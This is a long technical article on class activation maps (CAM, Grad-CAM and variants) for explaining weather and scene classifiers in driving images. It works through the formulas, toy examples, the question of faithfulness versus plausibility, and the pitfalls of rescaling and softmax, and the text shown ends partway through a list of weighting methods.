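# Class activation mapping for explaining scene classification in driving images

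## Scene classification in driving and what a heatmap is meant to explain

A class activation map is a heatmap that shows which parts of an image raised a neural network's score for a class. When the map is laid over the image, bright areas mark the regions that raised the score most. Researchers used these maps in early work on locating objects, and now also apply them to networks that label an entire driving scene, for example as rainy, a highway, or dangerous.

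Scene classification gives a whole image one label without locating anything in it. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* (Huang, Berrio et al., 2025), a survey of 78 driving datasets, distinguishes this task from those that also locate things. Object localisation draws a box around one object, and object detection draws one around every object of interest. Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a category such as road, car or sky, so two overlapping cars merge into one region.

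### Labels for whole scenes

*BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) is a widely used source of scene labels, with 100,000 driving videos from the United States, each 40 seconds long. The team tagged one frame of each video with one of six weather conditions, one of six scene types and one of three times of day. The images are spread very unevenly across these categories. The supplement to *BDD100K* (2020) lists 53,525 clear images but 181 foggy ones, and 61,960 city streets but 40 gas stations. The team's baseline network got only about 50 to 60 per cent of the weather and scene tags right, and later classifiers on other datasets have scored much higher. For 10,000 of the videos, the dataset also includes an image with pixel labels, which researchers need to measure how much of a heatmap falls on road, car or sky.

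Other work has added finer labels. *Additional Context Annotation for the BDD100K Dataset* adds 11 attributes to about 80,000 of the images, including precipitation, tunnels, reflections and whether the windshield is clear. *Structured Labeling Enables Faster Vision-Language Models for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes NuScenes-S, a dataset whose labels include road condition (smooth, rough, wet, icy, under construction) and driving area (such as intersection, roundabout or parking lot).

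Danger is a less settled label. The Car Crash Dataset, which the survey includes, combines 1,500 crash videos from YouTube with 3,000 ordinary ones from BDD100K, so its label records whether a crash happened. But Huang and colleagues distinguish objective risk, the actual probability of an accident, from subjective risk, the probability that a driver estimates. A network trained on people's ratings of danger or stress learns to predict their reactions, and a heatmap can at best explain how it makes those predictions.

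### From photograph to class score

*Style-Based Neural Architectures for Real-Time Weather Classification* (Ouattara, Duthon and colleagues, 2026) provides a convenient running example. Its models sort images into sun, rain, snow and fog, fast enough for use in a moving vehicle. Its best model is a convolutional neural network made from the first nine layers of ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network. After training on 120,000 images, it reached an F1 score of 98.84 per cent on 12,000 test images from the same collection. F1 combines the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of actual cases it finds. On four public datasets not used in training, the score fell to between 79 and 94 per cent.

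Suppose the input is a photograph of a wet street. The first layer has a set of filters, each a small grid of learned weights. Each filter slides over the image, and at every position the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. The sum is large where the patch resembles the filter's pattern, perhaps a vertical edge or a bright speckle. The grid of these sums is the filter's feature map. The next layer applies its own filters to the first layer's feature maps, and so on.

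Each value in a feature map depends on a region of the photograph, called its receptive field, which grows with each layer. Early layers therefore respond to edges and textures, and later ones to parts of objects and then whole objects. A network trained to recognise objects must identify a car in any light, so its late layers learn to ignore brightness, contrast and colour. The team shortened the network because those properties distinguish rain from sun. *Heuristic Style Transfer for Real-Time, Efficient Weather Attribute Detection* (Ouattara, Duthon and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on twelve weather-related tasks, reports a mean F1 of 0.90 for the full ResNet-50 and 0.99 for the shortened one.

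What remains is to get from a stack of feature maps to one label. A common way is global average pooling, which replaces each of the last feature maps by the mean of its values. Write $m_k$ for the mean of feature map $k$. The final layer has a weight $w_k^c$ for every pair of feature map and class, plus a constant $b_c$, and the class score is

$$s_c = b_c + \sum_k w_k^c \, m_k .$$

One variant in the companion paper ends this way. Averaging discards position, so $m_k$ is the same whether the wet texture was at the top or bottom of the image. The feature maps still contain position before they are averaged, and a class activation map gets its locations from them. Grad-CAM, the version the weather team used, weights those maps by their effect on the class score and adds them together.

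Finally, a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}} .$$

If a classifier gives an image scores of 4 for rain, 2 for fog, 1 for snow and 0 for sun, the softmax probability of rain is about 83 per cent. If the fog score drops to 0, the probability of rain rises to 92 per cent even though the rain score is unchanged. A heatmap for the probability would therefore mix evidence for rain with evidence against fog, which is a good reason to explain the class score instead.

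### Which models label driving scenes now

Researchers still regularly use convolutional networks for this work. *Weather-Aware Domain Adaptation for Street-View Weather Recognition* (Maghsoumi, Atia and Fallah, 2026) compares four of them (ResNet-50, EfficientNet, VGG and DenseNet) on five weather classes. It focuses on the drop in accuracy when a network trained on ordinary weather photographs is applied to street images. Hybrid networks are also common. The companion paper combines convolutional layers with attention, a mechanism that learns how much weight to give each position. One of its hybrids has about 2.4 million parameters and processes 25 frames a second on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist computer.

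Transformers, which rely on attention throughout and can relate any part of an image to any other, have been adopted more slowly. *An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification* (2026) describes their use for classification in traffic as relatively nascent. One example is *Comparative study of adapting pre-trained models for driving behavior video captioning* (2026), which uses the video transformer TimeSformer to predict the weather, surroundings and time of day in BDD100K.

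Vision-language models take an image and a written instruction and answer in text. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) compares four of them, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on elements of driving scenes such as weather and road signs, without training them for the task. In *Multi-Agent Visual-Language Reasoning for Comprehensive Highway Scene Understanding* (2025), the small open model Qwen2.5-VL 7B recognised every snowy scene and over 90 per cent of clear ones, but classified some rainy scenes as clear when the signs of rain were faint. Ouattara and colleagues rule out large vision-language models for real-time use on board because they need too much computation. A class activation map is computed from feature maps and a class score. A convolutional classifier provides both, but a model that answers in text has no final layer with one score for "rain", so the method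 cannot be applied to it directly.

### Why there is no correct box for rain

When a network labels a picture "car", a person can check the heatmap by drawing a box around the car and seeing whether the heatmap falls inside it. Object localisation researchers routinely check predicted boxes in a similar way. They divide the area where the predicted and correct boxes overlap by the total area the two cover, and usually count a result above one half as a success. This kind of check doesn't work for a label such as "rain", because nobody can draw a box around rain.

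Whether a heatmap shows a legitimate reason for a label depends on the rule used to assign that label. The annotation prompt in *AnchorReasoning* (2026) labels a scene rainy if it has any one of active rainfall, a wet road with reflections, puddles, or wipers in use. A heatmap on the puddles and a heatmap on the wipers could therefore both show legitimate reasons in the same photograph. In *VLM-CASE* (2026), however, where a vision-language model classifies the scene in front of the car, a wet road without falling rain counts as clear. A network that relied on road reflections to identify rain would have a good reason under the first rule but not the second, even though its heatmap could be identical in both cases.

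Another difficulty is that the evidence for a class may not be confined to one region. Ouattara and colleagues hypothesise that weather is a matter of style. Rain dulls colours and makes surfaces reflective, fog blurs outlines, and snow makes different objects look alike. If they are right, much of the evidence for a weather class lies in the appearance of everything in view. Darkness at night is similar. The evidence for danger may lie in a relation, such as the gap between a child and an oncoming car, which a heatmap that highlights the child captures only in part. For the companion paper, three people annotated each of 503,875 images and the majority decided the label. These labels can establish whether it was raining, but they apply to the whole image and contain no locations, so they cannot show which pixels the network should have relied on.

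### Faithfulness and plausibility

Without a bounding box to check against, people judge a heatmap by whether it looks sensible. Ouattara and colleagues show a Grad-CAM image of a rainy scene and observe that in many cases the highlighted areas are those a human would also pick, "thereby reinforcing confidence in the model's decisions". They don't report how many cases. The larger problem is that their inference conflates two properties of an explanation.

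Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, clearly distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. They were writing about language processing, but the distinction applies equally to images. An explanation can have either property without the other. They argue that human judgement can measure only plausibility, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They reject human-made reference answers for the same reason, since these record what the model should have used. By that standard, even comparing a heatmap with the box around the car does not test faithfulness, because a network may recognise cars by the road beneath them, and a faithful heatmap would then miss the box.

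The weather classifier shows how a heatmap could be faithful but implausible. It mistook white gravel for snow, and the Grad-CAM heatmap for that photograph highlights the gravel. The map is implausible because gravel does not make a scene snowy. If it is faithful, though, it is more useful than a plausible map would be, because it exposes a shortcut that the team can try to remove. Anyone who chose a heatmap method by how reasonable its images look would tend to discard the one that revealed this error.

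Both readings assume that the heatmap is faithful, meaning that it shows what the classifier used. If it isn't, the rain image cannot support confidence in the classifier, and the gravel image cannot diagnose the error. The diagnosis has some further support, since the prediction was wrong and white gravel resembles snow, but a direct check would be to cover the gravel and see whether the snow score falls. Jacovi and Goldberg likewise treat a heatmap as a testable claim about which parts of the input mattered.

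In the companion paper, Ouattara and colleagues found that when models classified the sky, those with attention had heatmaps concentrated on the sky, which they took as a sign of relevant focus, while those without attention had more diffuse ones. For the shortened ResNet-50, however, attention barely changed the F1 score on the test images, which was 0.9873 with attention and 0.9870 without. The more concentrated heatmaps may still accurately reflect a network that relies more on the sky, but their concentration is not evidence that they do.

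Usefulness is not evidence of faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever a language model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasons. A more worrying possibility for a safety engineer, raised in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022), is that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may deceive people into believing that a model follows a rationale it does not.

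No one has a direct measure of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still calls validating faithfulness an open problem, because researchers have to use indirect tests that rest on different assumptions and can give different results across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg expected that no method would ever be strictly faithful, and proposed asking instead how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

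### Heatmaps of networks and maps of human gaze

The term "saliency map" can mean either a heatmap of what a network used or a map of where people look. Maps of where people look are common in driving research. An eye tracker records people's gaze as they drive or watch a driving video, and researchers merge the recorded points into a density map that can look much like a Grad-CAM image. Huang and colleagues describe one such dataset, BDD-A, for which 45 people watched 1,435 clips of braking events in a laboratory. *SGAP-Gaze* (2026) reports recordings from 35 people who each drove on real roads for about an hour.

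Heatmaps have no ground truth to be scored against, and using human gaze in its place would again measure plausibility, as asking people for their opinions does. The match would also be hard to interpret. Drivers' gaze in the SGAP-Gaze recordings gathers in the middle of the forward view, as expected when steering a car, so a heatmap that was always bright in the centre would score fairly well whatever the network had used. Where people look also depends on their task. *DiffAttn* (2026) uses a gaze dataset filmed entirely in rain, with 30 viewers for every frame. The dataset records what people watch in traffic when it rains, which may not be what they use to recognise that it is raining.

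Gaze is also not a reliable guide to what mattered in the scene. Huang and colleagues stress that eye-tracking data show where drivers looked, not where they should have looked. In one near-miss from the accident dataset DADA-2000, the recorded gaze is on a woman beside the car while a child crosses the road.

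## How CAM and Grad-CAM compute a heatmap

A network's heatmap, unlike a map of where people look, comes from a short calculation, so we can say exactly what its values mean. In CAM, the original method, each value is one location's contribution to the class score. Grad-CAM extends the idea to networks whose score cannot be divided so neatly, and its values are harder to interpret. Both methods also leave some choices to the user, which can produce quite different heatmaps from the same network and photograph.

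### Dividing the class score among positions

CAM applies to networks that end in global average pooling and a single linear layer. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, obtained it by changing the order of two sums. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, and let $Z$ be the number of positions in the map. The mean $m_k$ is the sum of the $A^k_{ij}$ divided by $Z$, so the class score is

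$$s_c = b_c + \sum_k w_k^c \, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = b_c + \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

The expression in brackets has one value for each position, and it is the class activation map:

$$M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}.$$

The class score is therefore exactly the mean of the map's values plus the constant $b_c$. Zhou and colleagues write the pooling as a sum instead of a mean and set the constant to zero, so in their version the score is the sum of the map's values.

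Suppose a rain classifier has just two feature maps on a 2×2 grid. The first responds to grey sky and is active at the top left. The second responds to reflections on the road and is active at the bottom right. If their weights for rain are 1 and 0.5, the map is

$$M^{\text{rain}} = 1\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + 0.5\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

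The heatmap's mean is 5/4, or 1.25. Averaging the two feature maps first gives 1 and 0.5, and the last layer then computes 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5, which is also 1.25 (taking the constant as zero). The sky contributed 1 to this rain score and the reflections 0.25.

This fully explains the network's last step but none of the earlier ones. The 4 at the top left is the output of many layers and depends on everything in that position's receptive field. In a deep network, the receptive field can cover most of the photograph, so some of the 4 may come from pixels well outside the top-left quarter, but the enlarged heatmap places all of it there.

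*Streetify* (Alhasoun and González, 2019) describes an early use of CAM on street images. Alhasoun and González trained networks to sort Google Street View images of Boston into ten types of street, such as alley, park, highway ramp and commercial throughway. They labelled the streets with a procedure from San Francisco's planners that combines the land use beside a street with the street's role in the transport network. Their ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, classified 85.64 per cent of the validation images correctly. CAM works on unmodified ResNets because they already end in global average pooling and one linear layer. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, describe a single linear last layer as a dominant design since ResNet.

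The Boston heatmaps look reasonable. They highlight red-brick walls, trash bins and parking spots at the backs of buildings for alleys, corrugated steel walls and a cargo truck for industrial streets, roadside trees for parks, and the road surface for highways. Alhasoun and González show two images of each type, which is enough to illustrate the method but not to establish how often a wall or a bin is highlighted. They also identified the objects themselves. CAM gives only a position and a strength, so a person has to decide whether the relevant thing at that position is the bin or the brick behind it.

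Many of the popular networks of 2015 ended in several fully connected layers, which CAM does not allow. In these layers every output has a separate weight for every input value, so the same feature can count differently at different positions. Zhou and colleagues replaced them with global average pooling and retrained the networks on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes of object. In most cases accuracy fell by one or two percentage points. AlexNet's error rose much more, from 42.6 to 51.1 per cent, so they added two convolutional layers, which reduced it to 44.9. Someone who wants to explain a classifier that is already in use may not be willing to retrain it, and the retrained network would be a different one.

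### Weights from gradients

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, avoided this by estimating the weights instead of reading them from the last layer. They begin with the gradient $\partial s_c / \partial A^k_{ij}$, which is the rate at which the class score changes when one value in one feature map increases slightly. Software obtains all of these gradients together by working backwards once from the class score to the feature maps. The weight of a feature map is the average of its gradients over all positions:

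$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

The heatmap is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with zero in place of any negative value (an operation called ReLU):

$$L^c_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

The last step is to enlarge the result to the size of the photograph, usually by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a blend of the nearest grid values. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still teaches the same sequence of gradient, average, weighted sum and ReLU.

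For a network that ends in global average pooling, Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM apart from a constant factor and the missing negative values. To see why, increase a single value $A^k_{ij}$ by a small amount $\delta$. The mean of that feature map rises by $\delta/Z$, so the class score rises by $w_k^c\,\delta/Z$. The gradient is therefore $w_k^c/Z$, and it is the same at every position. Averaging $Z$ equal numbers changes nothing, so $\alpha_k^c = w_k^c/Z$ and

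$$L^c_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \frac{w_k^c}{Z} A^k_{ij}\Big) = \frac{1}{Z}\max\big(0,\ M^c_{ij}\big).$$

In the rain example, $Z$ is 4. The gradients are 0.25 throughout the first feature map and 0.125 throughout the second. The Grad-CAM values are 1 at the top left and 0.25 at the bottom right, a quarter of the CAM values. *Grad-CAM* states in its main text that the two sets of weights are equal, but the proof in its appendix includes the factor $1/Z$. Selvaraju and colleagues note there that this factor disappears when software rescales the map for display.

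The methods differ when fully connected layers follow the feature maps. A wet texture might then raise the rain score a lot at the bottom of the image, where the road is, and very little at the top. The gradients would differ between these positions, but Grad-CAM averages them into one weight for the whole feature map. Because the later layers are nonlinear, the gradients also describe only how the score responds to small changes in the feature maps. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore call the weight a "partial linearization" of the rest of the network. For such networks, the map no longer averages to the class score, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that it can mark regions the network cannot use.

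Unlike CAM, Grad-CAM needs no retraining. Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to an unmodified VGG-16, a network with three fully connected layers, which had a classification error of 30.38 per cent on ImageNet, against 33.40 for the version rebuilt for CAM. They also drew boxes around the brightest regions of the heatmaps and compared them with the correct boxes. Grad-CAM located objects about as well as CAM. Its error was slightly lower for the network's first guess (56.51 per cent against 57.20) and slightly higher when any of five guesses could count (46.41 against 45.14).

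Grad-CAM requires only a number with a gradient, so it can use something other than a class score. For a network that writes captions, Selvaraju and colleagues used the logarithm of the caption's probability. In principle, this approach could produce heatmaps for models that describe a driving scene in words, though each heatmap would explain a whole sentence rather than a single label such as "rain".

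### The layer sets the size of the smallest detail

Grad-CAM users must choose which layer's feature maps to weight, and most choose the last convolutional layer. By that layer, a standard ResNet has reduced a 224×224 image to a 7×7 grid, so each cell is 32 pixels wide. Interpolation spreads the heatmap's 49 values over 50,176 pixels, which produces the smooth outlines in published heatmaps. If an outline closely follows the edge of a car, it does so by chance.

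The same arithmetic gives the resolution of the Boston heatmaps. Street View supplied images of up to 640 pixels a side, covering about 90 degrees. If software shrinks such an image to 224 pixels a side, the usual input size for a ResNet, each heatmap cell is about 91 original pixels across and covers 13 degrees of the view on average. A trash bin a few metres away fits inside one cell with some of the wall behind it, so the heatmap for an alley could not have shown which of the two raised the score.

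Earlier layers have finer grids. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shallow layer with a 56×56 grid, where each cell is 4 pixels wide. But shallow layers detect edges and textures that many classes share, and their heatmaps are noisy. Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps of a cat became steadily worse as they moved to earlier layers of VGG-16. In a 200-layer ResNet, the maps marked the right animal throughout the last group of layers, which share one grid size, but failed in the groups before it. Domeniconi and colleagues try to combine the benefits of both by using deep maps to clean up shallow ones.

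Another solution is to change the network so that its last layer has a finer grid. Zhou and colleagues removed some of GoogLeNet's later layers, which took the grid from 7×7 to 14×14. The error in placing boxes fell from 60.09 to 56.40 per cent, but the error in naming the object rose from 31.9 to 35.0 per cent. Zhou and colleagues attribute the original network's poorer localisation to its coarse grid.

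The usual argument for explaining a deep layer assumes that the evidence consists of objects, so it is weaker for weather. Ouattara and colleagues cut their ResNet-50 short because early features preserve the colour and texture that distinguish rain from sun. Their classifier's last convolutional layer would be an early layer in the full network, but it is still the right one to explain because the class score comes from it, and how directly the score depends on the feature maps matters more than how deep they are.

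### The predicted class or a rival

Each heatmap is computed for one class, which can be one the network did not predict. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the map for "dome" covers the round upper part of a building, and the map for "palace" covers the flat lower part. In a photograph of a dog and a cat from Selvaraju and colleagues, each map covers the right animal. The maps can easily differ in both pictures because the evidence for the two labels is in different places.

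Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, computed heatmaps for a network's top two predicted classes for the same image, took the brightest 5 per cent of pixels in each and measured the overlap. A method passed if the median overlap was significantly below one half. They tested five existing CAM-family methods on four convolutional networks and two sets of images, and most of them failed. Grad-CAM often produced nearly identical heatmaps for the two classes, even when the classes were barely related.

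Williamson and colleagues treat this as a defect of the heatmaps, but two similar maps can both be correct. Suppose that in the rain example the weights for fog are 1 and −0.5, because grey sky is as typical of fog as of rain while sharp reflections count against it. The map for fog is

$$M^{\text{fog}} = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix},$$

and the fog score is 0.75. The brightest cell is the sky in both maps, and rightly so, because the sky did raise both scores. It just had nothing to do with the choice between them. Subtracting one map from the other gives

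$$M^{\text{rain}} - M^{\text{fog}} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},$$

whose mean, 0.5, is the exact gap between the two scores. The classifier preferred rain to fog entirely because of the reflections, which are the fainter of the two marks in the rain heatmap.

Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, argue that a map for one class is insufficient because features that support that class may support its rivals equally. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) adapts Grad-CAM to the question "Why P, rather than Q?", using gradients that represent the difference between the predicted class and a chosen rival. *CASE* averages the gradients of the classes that the network most often confuses with the target, then removes from the target's gradient whatever points in the same direction as that average. This is different from subtracting the maps. Applied to rain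 with fog as the only rival, it changes the rain weights from 1 and 0.5 to 0.4 and 0.8, and the sky and the reflections come out equally bright. The sky is less dominant than before but still appears, although it did not favour rain over fog at all.

In *Streetify*, Inception-v3 tended to confuse highways with highway ramps. The heatmaps from another network, ResNet18, highlight the road for both street types, which is plausible but doesn't help explain the confusion. A map of the difference between the highway score and the ramp score would be more useful.

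### Class score or probability

*Grad-CAM* specifies that the method uses the class score before softmax. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, found that some software uses the probability after softmax instead, so two heatmaps labeled Grad-CAM may explain different quantities.

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave the classic reason to prefer the score, which is that a probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. They generated artificial images to show what a network had learned about each class, and when they maximised the probability instead of the score, the images were less clear.

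For heatmaps the difference has a simple form. Write $r$ for a rival class. Differentiating the softmax function gives

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = p_c(1-p_c)\left[\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} - \sum_{r\neq c} \frac{p_r}{1-p_c}\,\frac{\partial s_r}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right].$$

The fractions $p_r/(1-p_c)$ add up to 1. Before negative values are removed, the map for a class's probability is therefore proportional to the map for its score minus a weighted average of the maps for its rivals, with the most probable rivals weighted most. For the classifier that scored a photograph 4 for rain, 2 for fog, 1 for snow and 0 for sun, the probability map for rain is proportional to the rain map minus 0.67 of the fog map, 0.24 of the snow map and 0.09 of the sun map. Using the probability is already a way to ask why the network chose rain over the alternatives.

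Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated Wang and Wang's experiments with a VGG-16 trained to recognise bird species, using images for which the second guess had a probability above 0.1. The score maps for the first and second guesses looked much alike, while the probability maps were almost complementary. They also blurred everything except the regions with positive values for the second guess. This raised the second guess's average share of the top two classes' combined probability from 29 per cent to 46 per cent with the score map and to 76 per cent with the probability map, so the probability maps were clearly better at finding what separated the two species.

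Gradients of the probability include the factor $p_c(1-p_c)$, which is about 0.14 when the probability of rain is 83 per cent and 0.0001 when it is 99.99 per cent. The gradients therefore almost vanish when the network is most confident. For this reason, Lerma and Lucas suggest that Grad-CAM may do better with the class score, although they generally favour the probability.

A fundamental objection to using the class score is that softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If that amount varies with the image, it changes the gradients of the scores. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) makes this observation and concludes that such gradients are trivial to manipulate.

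The rain example shows how bad this can be. Add 2 to the weight of the reflections for both rain and fog. Both scores rise by 1, so the network still gives rain a probability of 62 per cent and fog 38. On any other photograph, too, the two scores would rise by equal amounts and the probabilities would stay the same. But the two maps are now

$$M^{\text{rain}} = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad M^{\text{fog}} = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

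The brightest part of the rain heatmap has moved from the sky to the road, although the classifier behaves identically. The difference between the maps has not changed. Lerma and Lucas suggest that two training runs could produce networks related in this way, but they do not measure how much trained networks differ in this respect.

The class score is still the right target for explaining what raised the rain score, but it is questionable for explaining why the label was rain, since the score alone does not determine the label. A difference between class-score maps, weighted as in the formula above, avoids both problems because it doesn't change when all the scores shift together and it leaves out the factor that makes the gradients vanish.

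### What disappears with the negative values

Selvaraju and colleagues remove negative values to show only what supports a class, since they expect negative areas to belong to other objects. When they kept the negative values, the error in placing boxes on ImageNet rose from 59.65 to 74.98 per cent. This is a strong argument for removing them when the aim is to find an object, but it has little bearing on weather, where there is no box to find and evidence against a class may be as informative as evidence for it.

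ReLU changes the value of the reflections in the fog map from −1 to 0, the same value as the two cells where nothing happened. A person looking at the heatmap therefore cannot tell a region that had no effect from one that counted heavily against the class. When Eriksson and colleagues left out the ReLU, the negative areas were much larger than the positive ones in every Grad-CAM example they displayed for the class score. Wang and Wang had reported the opposite, and Eriksson and colleagues suspect the results differ because the two teams drew their heatmaps differently.

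Reversing the sign of the gradients before applying ReLU recovers this information by keeping only the negative evidence. Selvaraju and colleagues call the result a counterfactual explanation, because removing what is in those regions should make the network more confident of the class. For fog, the reversed map would show only the reflections. When comparing two classes, the difference between their maps is correct only if the subtraction comes before the ReLU.

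### Rescaling each map separately

A display needs values between 0 and 1, so software usually rescales each heatmap before colouring it. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (2021) gives the two common formulas. One sets negative values to zero and divides by the maximum. The other, min-max rescaling, subtracts the minimum and divides by the range:

$$M' = \frac{M - \min M}{\max M - \min M}.$$

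Dividing by the maximum preserves the proportions between a map's values but discards their absolute size. If the sky and the reflections in a second photograph activate the same two feature maps a tenth as strongly, its CAM values are 0.4 and 0.1, and they contribute 0.125 to the rain score instead of 1.25. After rescaling, both photographs have a value of 1 in the sky and 0.25 on the road, so their heatmaps are identical. The matching heatmaps don't show that the sky was equally important in both photographs.

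In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer", the dog's breed, about $10^{-20}$. The heatmaps for the dog and the cat still covered the right animals. They present this as robustness to adversarial noise, but it also means that a bright, well-placed heatmap for a class is no evidence that the network gave the class more than a negligible probability.

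Rescaling discards a map's original strength, which can help determine whether a class is in the image. In another test, Selvaraju and colleagues treated a class as absent if the highest value in its map fell below a threshold, and otherwise checked whether the brightest point lay on the right object. Grad-CAM was correct 70.58 per cent of the time, compared with 60.30 per cent for an older method. The test only works on maps that have not been rescaled, because rescaling sets every maximum to 1.

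Min-max rescaling also causes trouble by moving the zero point. The original fog map runs from −1 to 4, so a cell with no effect on the score gets a value of 0.2. If the reflections had counted against fog more strongly, with a value of −6, the same cell would get 0.6 and look fairly important. *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) reports that exceptionally low minimums are not rare, and that they make almost the whole picture light up. A very high value instead squeezes all the others towards zero. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, warns that outliers can make a map uninformative under either formula unless the extreme values are clipped first.

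*Visual-TCAV* (2024), which computes heatmaps for named concepts instead of classes, tested min-max rescaling, applied to each image separately, on 200 images with an artificial tag and 200 without one. Rescaling gave competitive results where the tag was present but substantially increased the activation where it was absent. A heatmap for rain on a dry street could mislead in the same way, because rescaling always makes some part of the heatmap bright.

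Using one scale for all the images in a comparison solves this. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) divides every map by the 99th percentile of the values in the whole set, so that a few extreme pixels don't determine the scale. On such a scale, the second rain photograph would appear a tenth as bright as the first.

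## Other weighting rules, and heatmaps that mark regions the network cannot use

Grad-CAM weights each feature map by its average gradient, but many other weightings are possible. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers on CAM-style methods and notes that most differ in how they weight the feature maps, which layer they explain and how they evaluate the result. New rules keep appearing, and *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (November 2026) proposes a method that adapts to each input image.

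When a heatmap is meant to show what a network used, the most important difference between methods is whether they give a whole feature map one weight or a separate weight at each position. With a single weight, the heatmap can highlight a region that has no effect on the class score.

### One weight for each feature map

Grad-CAM and six well-known alternatives all build the heatmap as

$$L_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

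and differ only in the weight $\alpha_k$. The formulas below write $g^k_{ij}$ for the gradient $\partial s_c/\partial A^k_{ij}$ and leave out the class $c$ elsewhere.

Grad-CAM++ is meant for photographs that contain several objects of the same class, where a plain average of the gradients may locate some of them badly. It uses a weighted sum of the positive gradients instead:

$$\alpha_k = \sum_{i,j} a^k_{ij}\,\max(0,\, g^k_{ij}), \qquad a^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{2 + g^k_{ij}\sum_{p,q} A^k_{pq}}.$$

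Negative gradients count as zero, so positions where a feature lowers the class score have no effect on that feature's weight. The original derivation involves second and third derivatives, but this simplified form needs only the gradients that Grad-CAM already uses, so it takes about the same amount of computation, one forward and one backward pass through the network.

Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, found that dropping the negative gradients accounts for nearly all of the difference between Grad-CAM++ and Grad-CAM. When they ran 10,000 photographs through VGG-16, the coefficients $a^k_{ij}$ were almost always close to 1/2, and a constant factor disappears when software rescales the map. They also darkened 4,219 photographs everywhere except where the heatmap was bright, and compared the network's probabilities for the correct class.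 Compared with Grad-CAM, these were typically 1.24 times as high with Grad-CAM++ and 1.16 times as high with a version of Grad-CAM that only drops negative gradients. With gradients of the probability instead of the class score, the two figures were 1.27 and 1.25.

They also found two mistakes in the derivation. It treats the coefficients as constants although they depend on the feature maps, and it tries to get a unique solution from one equation with many unknowns. The formula is also unstable, because the coefficient becomes extremely large in magnitude when the denominator is close to zero. Over the 10,000 photographs, the coefficients ranged from about −1.4 million to 560,000.

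Dropping negative gradients may help locate objects, but it removes evidence that matters for weather. In the rain example, the reflections had a weight of −0.5 for fog. All their gradients for fog are negative, so a method that drops negative gradients gives the reflections no weight. Subtracting the fog map from the rain map then leaves 1 at the reflections, although the true difference between the two classes there is 2. Grad-CAM removes negative values only at the end, so a user can subtract the maps before that step.

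*Axiom-based Grad-CAM* (2020) starts from two requirements. Under sensitivity, the total that a feature map adds to the heatmap should equal the fall in the class score when that feature map is removed. Under conservation, the heatmap's total should equal the class score. The resulting method, XGrad-CAM, meets them as closely as it can by averaging the gradients with more weight on positions where the feature is active:

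$$\alpha_k = \sum_{i,j} \frac{A^k_{ij}}{\sum_{p,q} A^k_{pq}}\; g^k_{ij}.$$

This also takes one forward and one backward pass.

Ablation-CAM does without gradients and measures the fall in the score directly. It sets one feature map to zero, runs the rest of the network again to get a new score $s_{-k}$, and uses the relative change as the weight:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{s - s_{-k}}{s}.$$

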